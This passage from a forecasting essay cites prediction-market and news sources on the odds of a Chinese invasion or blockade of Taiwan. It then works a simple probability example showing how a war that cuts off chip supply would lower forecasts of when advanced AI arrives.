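The invasion figures come from Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) and Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*. Manifold, where people bet play money, settles its question according to Metaculus' resolution, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The blockade figures come from Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), which had only 90 forecasters.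 They matter more for AI because a blockade is enough to stop the supply of chips, though a short one might delay compute growth by less than a year.

All three forecasts were made before US officials changed their view. They now think an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Corruption purges have set back China's military and left only two active officials on its once seven-member top command. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the current ruling party won again, one official said, 2028 would become "pretty sporty". These developments lower the odds of an invasion in 2027 but may only delay the danger by a year or two.

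How much the risk of war should change a forecast depends on when the forecaster expects advanced AI. Someone who expects it in 2027 can nearly ignore the risk of an invasion of Taiwan. If Metaculus is right, there is about a 40 percent chance that an invasion would come before AI that is expected in 2035. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if there is no war. If there is a 30 percent chance that a war cuts off Taiwan's chips before then, and this would lower the chance of AI to 30 percent, the combined forecast is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30, or 44 percent.
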